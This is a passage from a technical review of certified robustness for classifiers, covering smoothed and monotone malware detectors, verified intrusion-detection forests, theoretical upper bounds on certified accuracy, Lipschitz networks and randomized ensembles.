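With the chosen features, certifying the network lowers its AUC by 21 points to 69%, which is poor for a malware detector, given that random guessing gets 50%. The ordinary network also withstood every attack in the experiment, so the certificate adds protection only against attacks the experiment did not include.

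ERDALT improves on the ordinary network in both columns, but a simpler method did better. Gimenez and colleagues removed every standard feature that any of the example attacks had lowered and trained an ordinary random forest on the rest. The forest had an AUC of 95.2% and withstood all the attacks, but it too has no certificate.

A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a tolerable false alarm rate. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) reports that boosted trees had an AUC of about 95% on a type of network attack absent from their training data, yet detected only 10% of those attacks when set to flag 1% of harmless traffic. Even a 1% false alarm rate would produce almost 10,000 false alarms on 999,000 harmless files.

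### Smoothed detectors

Smoothed detectors defend against a different attacker, who can make any kind of change up to a limited size. DRSM, by Saha and colleagues, divides a program's bytes into windows, labels each window separately with a neural network and takes a majority vote. Its certificate covers changes to one continuous run of bytes. If the run is shorter than a window, it touches at most two windows, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than four votes. RS-Del, by Huang and colleagues, instead takes a vote over copies of the program with random bytes deleted. Its certificate covers a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced bytes.

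Gimenez and colleagues object that limiting the size of an attacker's change is unrealistic for malware, because nobody looks at the bytes and an attacker can add as many as necessary. They also say that Huang and colleagues' smoothing significantly lowers accuracy. A monotone detector's certificate has no size limit but covers only additions, so each certificate covers attacks that the other doesn't.

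Two papers from 2026 apply smoothing to extracted features instead of raw bytes. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues divide 2,381 features of a Windows program into groups of about 50. They make 50 copies of these features, and in each copy they blank out a random 20% of the groups and add noise to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. They then calculate a certified radius from the majority vote across the copies. They designed the method to counter software that rewrites a malicious program's code without changing what it does.

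With these settings, the vote alone can't guarantee robustness. If an attacker changes a single feature, its new value appears without noise in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the copies. The base classifier could change its prediction on all of them, so even a unanimous vote could fall to 28%. A proof would also need to use another property of the base classifier.

The training also creates a risk of false alarms. Giri and colleagues add 15 blanked and noisy variants of each malicious program that an ordinary detector flags, but leave the harmless programs unchanged. The classifier could therefore learn that blanked groups are a sign of malware, even though every program the system checks in use has blanked groups, including harmless programs.

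The other paper, by Li, presents a method for protecting language models that read descriptions of network traffic. The method adds Gaussian noise only to the 14 to 27 features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet counts, port numbers and TCP flags (the yes-or-no markers that open, close and manage a connection). On two datasets, it correctly classified 55% to 100% of inputs with an L2 certificate large enough to cover a change of 0.05 to every such feature. It lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 10 points on one dataset.

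Training on noise contributed much more to this result than the choice of features. Certified accuracy on these datasets was 68% to 100% with noise training and 14% to 57% without it, whereas smoothing the same number of randomly chosen features came within two points of the selected features on average. On a third dataset, certified accuracy stayed at or below 24% until Li trained on four noisy copies of each example instead of two, which raised it to 76% for one language model and 69% for another.

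The median certified radius ranged from about 0.45 to 0.96, depending on the noise level. A radius of 0.45 is almost the largest possible with σ = 0.25 and the 200 noisy copies that Li used, so more copies would probably raise it. But even a radius of 0.96 doesn't cover switching a single TCP flag, which changes the feature from 0 to 1. The certificates therefore protect against small changes to packet sizes and counts, but not against some of the easiest changes an attacker can make.

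### Intrusion detection without pruning

Some ordinary forests get strong certificates without pruning. In November 2026, Zaro trained a random forest of 100 trees and a boosted ensemble of 300 on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of recorded network traffic. Both detected almost 100% of known attacks when their thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless traffic.

Zaro then wrote the search for an evasion as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the solver proves that the problem has no solution, no allowed alteration can evade the detector. The attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features, mainly the size, number and timing of the packets the attacker sends, along with totals and averages for the whole connection. The limit applied to each feature separately, on a logarithmic scale:

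| Limit | Typical largest change to a feature | Certified detection, random forest | Certified detection, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | multiplied by 1.9 | 99.8–99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | multiplied by 5.0 | 98.8–99.3% | 99.3–99.7% |

Verifying forests is NP-complete in general, but here the solver left only 49 of roughly 20,000 cases undecided, and the ranges come from those cases. Pruning these forests could have raised certified detection by at most about one percentage point, and the results on REWEMA suggest that it might have lowered clean accuracy by much more.

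The certificates depend heavily on which alterations Zaro allowed. The attacker couldn't change the server's responses, TCP flags, protocol fields or the initial window size (the limit a computer sets on incoming data when a connection opens). Zaro suspects that the trees rely largely on these fixed features, but hasn't tested this. The certificates don't cover Li's attacker, who can set the flags, the protocol and the initial window size directly. The same forests might be much easier for that attacker to fool.

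They also don't cover new kinds of attack. When Zaro left one family of attacks out of the training data at a time, the random forest detected 76% of the missing family on average and the boosted trees only 40%. The boosted trees caught 4% of password-guessing attacks when they had not trained on them. Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic caused a smaller problem. Both ensembles still detected more than 99% of known attacks, but the random forest's false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%. In a million connections that include 1,000 attacks, that increase adds about 6,000 false alarms.

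## Upper bounds on certified accuracy

Certified accuracies reported so far don't show how much higher certified accuracy could go. The data, the certification method or the way an ensemble combines its members can set an upper bound. The Lethal Dose Conjecture proposes such a bound for poisoned training data, but this section is about attacks that alter only the input.

### Why overlap costs more under attack

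Suppose a detector classifies traffic by a single number. For harmless traffic the number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10, and for malicious traffic anywhere from 8 to 18. The two classes are equally common. A number between 8 and 10 is equally likely to come from either class, so even the best threshold mislabels 10% of all inputs. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error.

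If the attacker can change the number by up to 1, every value within 1 of an input must get the same correct label. An input therefore fails if it lies within 1 of the threshold, even if it is classified correctly. With a threshold of 9, harmless inputs above 8 and malicious inputs below 10 fail, which is 20% of each class and twice the Bayes error. Moving the threshold slightly doesn't help, because it makes as many inputs fail in one class as it prevents from failing in the other.

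If the classes are further apart, the threshold can sit in empty space:

| Position of the two classes | Best clean accuracy | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 2 | 90% | 80% |
| Touching | 100% | 90% |
| Gap of 1 | 100% | 95% |
| Gap of 2 | 100% | 100% |

The attacker does no damage once the gap reaches twice the attacker's limit.

### An estimate for real images

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend this reasoning to real datasets. Their calculation has four steps:

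1. Estimate how densely each class fills the input space.
2. Spread the probability at each point evenly over all the points an attacker could reach from it. Mathematicians call this a convolution.
3. Give every point the label that is most likely after the spreading.
4. Count as lost all the spread-out probability that lies within the attacker's limit of a boundary between labels, plus any further away that has the wrong label.

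They prove that the spreading in step 2 never lowers the Bayes error. In tests on two synthetic datasets, spreading raises the error from 8.5% to 9.2% on Moons, which consists of two interlocking crescents, and from 5.4% to 9.7% on Chan, whose density changes more sharply. The full calculation caps certified accuracy on Moons at 85.7%, and a network trained for certification reached 84.2%.

For CIFAR-10, the calculation gives an upper bound of 67.49% on certified accuracy against an L-infinity attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 2/255. Zhang and Sun compare this with the best certified accuracy at the time, which had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. If the bound is right, there was room to improve by at most 4.65 percentage points.

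The bound is given to two decimal places but is much less certain than that. In step 1, Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each known image and adds up the bumps. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, spread over 3,072 dimensions, so the chosen width of the bumps largely determines how much the classes overlap. Their separate estimate of the Bayes error without an attack is at least 3.1%, which would limit clean accuracy to 96.9%. This estimate looks too high, because the classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 97.9% of test images correctly.

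The formula can also overstate the loss when the density is known exactly. In the example with a gap of 2, a threshold halfway between the classes makes every input robust, but the four steps count 2.5% of the probability as lost. This happens because step 2 already moves some inputs to the edge of the attacker's reach, and step 4 in effect lets the attacker move them again. The 67.49% figure is therefore an estimate, and a valid certified classifier could exceed it.

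Xu and Singh's pruned network later approached the bound, with 64.7% certified accuracy. Smoothed classifiers have L2 certificates, and a certificate of radius 0.5 covers a change of 2/255 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image, which has an L2 size of about 0.43. The diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues certifies 71% of images at that radius, passing the bound, with 91% clean accuracy.

Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition of robustness, which requires a classifier to give every neighbour of an input that neighbour's own true label. When they sampled many neighbours to test this, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10 and to almost zero on Moons, presumably because the two crescents overlap slightly almost everywhere. They suggest that researchers may need to rethink what they require of a robust classifier.

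### When a few alterations may succeed

Probabilistic robustness relaxes the requirement by letting a small share κ of the allowed perturbations change the predicted label. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, show that the best classifier for this goal gives each input the most common label in its neighbourhood, much as a smoothed classifier does.

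Suppose two inputs meet the relaxed requirement but have different labels. Any point that both can reach disagrees with at least one of them, so the region they share can cover at most a fraction 2κ of either neighbourhood. The two inputs must therefore be some distance apart. With n features and an L-infinity limit of ε, the best classifier still gives complete protection within a smaller radius of

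ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

With κ = 0.1, this is 0.55ε for two features but only 0.0005ε for the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, so the overlap between classes reduces accuracy much less than before. At a limit of 2/255, the best training method that Zhang and Sun tested met the relaxed requirement on 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images, or 90.8% with an added vote over 100 random neighbours. They estimate that the training method is within 0.2 percentage points of the upper bound.

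This standard suits a system that faces random disturbances, but it gives almost no protection against an attacker, who will search for the one alteration in ten that works.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a dataset on which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each Gaussian with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

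With 100 weak features and η = 0.3, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.6 can move every weak feature's mean from +0.3 to −0.3, or the reverse, which makes this classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because a change of 0.6 can't turn +1 into −1.

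"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" proves an upper bound on any classifier's accuracy under attack when the data has one strong feature and many weak ones. The attack shifts the weak features so that they indicate the other class. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's clean error is δ, its accuracy under this attack is at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can't exceed 19% under attack. The bound holds because an attacked input whose strong feature is right has the same distribution as an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features to get those ordinary inputs right, so it misclassifies most of the attacked ones.

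The proof shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that real images behave like this dataset. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured the distances between images of different classes. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differs by about 0.21 in the L-infinity norm. An attacker who can change each image by the common limit of 8/255 can close a gap of only about 0.06, even by perturbing both images.

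They also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class is correct on every input and robust at radius r. They therefore attribute the trade-off seen in practice to training methods, which either fail to make networks smooth enough or generalise poorly to new images.

The perfect classifier needs the distance from a new image to every possible image of each class, including images nobody has collected. A program that has only the training images can classify a new image by its nearest neighbours, but on raw CIFAR-10 pixels this is far less accurate than a neural network. The smallest gap between images of different classes would also shrink if the dataset contained more images.

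Zhang and Sun object that photographs lose information, so some images have no certain label. They point out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed on more than a third of them. However, ambiguity limits robustness only for inputs within the attacker's reach of a different label. A classifier can still give an ambiguous image and all its close neighbours the most likely label. The measured gaps make it doubtful that overlap between classes explains much of the accuracy lost at 2/255, but they don't show that anyone can learn the ideal classifier from 50,000 images.

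### How L-infinity certificates shrink

Smoothing has limits of its own, which are most severe for L-infinity attacks. Because an L2 certificate has to reach √d times as far to cover an L-infinity attack on d numbers, a smoothed classifier's L-infinity radius is only

σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d.

The table works this out for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet photographs at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours:

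| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55.4 | 388.0 |
| L-infinity radius given by an L2 radius of 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| L2 radius needed to cover 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| L2 radius needed to cover 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.17 |

With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, smoothing cannot certify an L2 radius above 3.8σ, so covering L∞ perturbations of 8/255 on ImageNet would require σ of at least 3.2. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that much noise would leave very little of the image visible. Even 2/255 is difficult to cover. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 29% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 3.0, which is slightly less than 2/255 requires.

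Other kinds of noise can't do much better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the image's pixel values. Independent noise partly cancels in the sum, but an attacker can shift every value in the same direction. With σ = 0.5, noise typically moves the sum of a CIFAR-10 image by 28, and an attacker who can change each value by up to 2/255 moves it by 24. On ImageNet, the noise moves the sum by 194 and the attacker by 1,181.

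The cancellation depends on σ and hardly at all on the shape of the noise. For any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each number, Kumar and colleagues show that the L-infinity radius is at most

σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this upper bound is 7.1σ/√d, while Gaussian noise achieves a radius of 2.3σ/√d. Another distribution could therefore improve the radius by at most a factor of about three in this case. Noise spread uniformly over a box is much worse, with a radius below 3.5σ/d.

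These theorems do not cover noise that is correlated between pixels. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) covered this case in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They proved that to certify an L-infinity radius of ε for every base classifier, noise of any distribution must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε√d on nearly all pixels.

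In all these results, σ stays fixed as d grows. Adding pixels that only repeat information does not reduce the L-infinity radius that can be certified. If every pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, √d doubles, but a classifier that averages each block can tolerate twice the σ, so the radius stays the same. Real photographs lie between this case and one in which every pixel is independent.

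### Splitting the image in two

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, say that L2 certificates also shrink with dimension. They rely on an earlier theorem that limits the certified radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a certain share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, the ball's radius is about σ√d, so √d cancels and the limit is roughly 5σ in any dimension. Their chart shows a decline because they set σ to 1/√d. Kumar and colleagues state that L2 certificates don't shrink with dimension in this way.

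The method itself does increase the radius. (It is unrelated to the dual smoothing of Sun and colleagues, which chooses a noise level for each input.) Xia and colleagues divide the pixels between two smaller images in a chequered pattern, smooth each with its own classifier and add the two vote shares. If the classifiers give label A with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified L2 radius is

(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

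When p₁ and p₂ are equal, this is √2 times the ordinary radius, because the attacker has to split the alteration between the two halves, and an L2 alteration of size 1 split equally puts only 0.71 into each. The L-infinity radius also grows by a factor of √2, but it still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Each classifier sees only half the pixels, but this loses little information because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The larger radius also means the same certificate needs less noise. With plain noise training on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy from 76.2% to 83.4%. With consistency training, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose by only two points.

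Xia and colleagues report their best figure, 67.9% at radius 0.5, with a diffusion denoiser. This is also slightly above the 67.49% bound. But they recombine the two noisy halves before denoising, arguing that an attack has only a minor influence on the denoiser. Each classifier's input then depends on both halves, whereas the proof requires it to depend on only one. Without that separation, the same votes guarantee a radius of only 0.35, so the 67.9% doesn't count as certified accuracy at 0.5.

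### Using more information about the base classifier

The standard certificate assumes the worst base classifier consistent with p_A, so it can greatly understate the robustness of an actual classifier. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) therefore argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the known limits come from current certificates, not from smoothing itself.

When noise is spread uniformly over a ball and the base classifier's decision boundary is a cone, the standard certificate underestimates the true robustness more as the cone gets sharper. In high dimensions, the certificate may give no guarantee even where an attack cannot change the prediction.

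They also give a test for such cases. If a label becomes more common when the noise gets slightly wider, the standard certificate can't be the best possible. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with uniform noise, this happened for nearly half of the correctly labelled images.

A certifier can obtain more information by measuring the base classifier under several kinds of noise while the deployed classifier still uses only one. Clean accuracy then stays the same, and the certificate can only improve. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that enough kinds of noise bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the true robustness. Two kinds are enough if the decision boundary is known in advance to be a cone. The general proof requires the number of kinds to grow exponentially with the dimension, and they don't provide a practical procedure.

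Extra information also can't help when the base classifier is as fragile as the standard proof assumes. The classifier that uses only the sum of the pixels is one example.

### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some methods report larger radii because they ignore noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the resulting certificates can be false. If a method discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest get label A, it would use p_A = 0.9, but only 9% of all copies were both kept and labelled A. The standard proof applies to the 9%, because an attacker who moves the input can also change the share of copies the method keeps.

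The correct radius for the same filtered classifier is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)),

where s_A and s_B are the shares of all copies that the method keeps and gives each of the top two labels. In an example with one feature and σ = 1, label A gets 58% of the remaining votes. The invalid formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.10. The correct formula gives exactly 0.10.

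Khilji and colleagues then examined a published method that keeps only copies labelled with more than 90% confidence. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the invalid calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.1%, the valid one gave 32.0%, and smoothing without the filter gave 39.2%. They searched 128 images and confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed inside the claimed radius.

The shares among the surviving copies do give a valid radius if the set of inputs that the filter keeps is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). For some other filters, a limit on how widely the surviving copies spread allows a larger radius than the correct formula above. With one such filter, using this limit raised the number of images certified at radius 0.2 from 725 to 892 out of 2,000. Ordinary smoothing without a filter certified 948.

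### Networks that need no noise

Lipschitz networks certify an L2 radius without noise. If a network's margin can change by at most K for each unit of L2 distance, a margin of m guarantees a radius of m/K. It is difficult to keep K small and still let the network learn. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build their networks mainly from operations that preserve distances, such as rotations of the internal features and shifts of features between neighbouring positions. They trained versions with up to two billion parameters.

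The table compares their best results with the best valid results for smoothing given earlier. Clean accuracy is in brackets.

| Data | LipNeXt | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.8% at radius 0.42 (92.7%) | 71% at radius 0.5 (91%) |
| ImageNet | 22.4% at radius 1.0 (41.0%) | 64% at radius 1.0 (79%) |

Smoothing certifies more images on both datasets, even though its radius on CIFAR-10 is larger. The ImageNet figure for smoothing comes from a small test, but even plain noise training beat LipNeXt there on both measures. Part of smoothing's lead probably comes from diffusion models and classifiers that others had already trained on large image datasets.

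LipNeXt avoids several limits that come from sampling. It never abstains, the number of noisy copies doesn't cap its certified radius, and its certificates hold with certainty after one run of the network. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses.

LipNeXt still loses clean accuracy when trained to certify larger radii. On ImageNet, the largest version had 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for a radius of 0.14 and 41.0% when trained for 1.0. This loss can't come from noise, because the network uses none. Its L2 radius also shrinks by a factor of √d when converted to L-infinity, as with any L2 certificate. Other deterministic methods avoid the conversion by bounding the effect of an L-infinity attack directly, which is how researchers reached 62.84% on CIFAR-10.

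LipNeXt's accuracy was still rising with its width. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers barely improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a larger network certified fewer images at radius 0.42 than a smaller one until Hu and colleagues added artificially generated training images. These results suggest that model size and training data currently limit certified accuracy, and that it can still rise before reaching any limit set by the images themselves.

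### Picking a member at random

Some ensembles pick one member at random for each input, which takes less computation than running them all. An attacker may know the members and their probabilities but not which one the ensemble will pick. Such an ensemble has no fixed label to certify, so researchers instead bound its expected accuracy under the worst attack.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) derived these bounds in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*. Let e₁ be the robust error of the most robust member, meaning the share of inputs on which some alteration within the limit makes it wrong. Let e₂ be the robust error of the next most robust, and so on. Whatever the probabilities, the ensemble's robust error is at least the smallest of

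e₁, e₂/2, e₃/3, …, e_M/M,

where M is the number of members. It is at most the robust error of the worst member. The lower bound describes the defender's best case, in which no single alteration fools two members. If the ensemble picks each of k members equally often, the attacker can then make it wrong on an input at most one time in k.

The lower bound on error gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which can change when a member joins or leaves:

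| Members' robust errors | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 66% | 78% |
| The same three and one with 90% | 78% |
| The same three and one with 80% | 80% |
| 40%, 50% | 75% |
| 50%, 66% | 67% |

A weak new member raises the upper bound only if its robust error is low enough for the size of the ensemble. Here, a fourth member needs a robust error below 88%. If one member has a robust error of 10% and all the others have 50%, random selection can beat the best member only if there are at least five others.

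Removing a member never raises this upper bound, but it can still raise the ensemble's actual accuracy. With two members, picking each half the time gives a robust error of

(e₁ + e₂ − c)/2,

where c is the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either member but never both with the same alteration. Random selection beats the better member only if c exceeds the difference between e₁ and e₂. With errors of 40% and 50% and c = 20%, the ensemble's error is 35%, so both members are worth keeping. With c = 5%, it is 42.5%, and the defender should remove the weaker member.

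These limits don't apply to voting. In the earlier example of three trees and a packet count, picking a tree at random gives the wrong answer a third of the time under attack, while the majority vote is always right.
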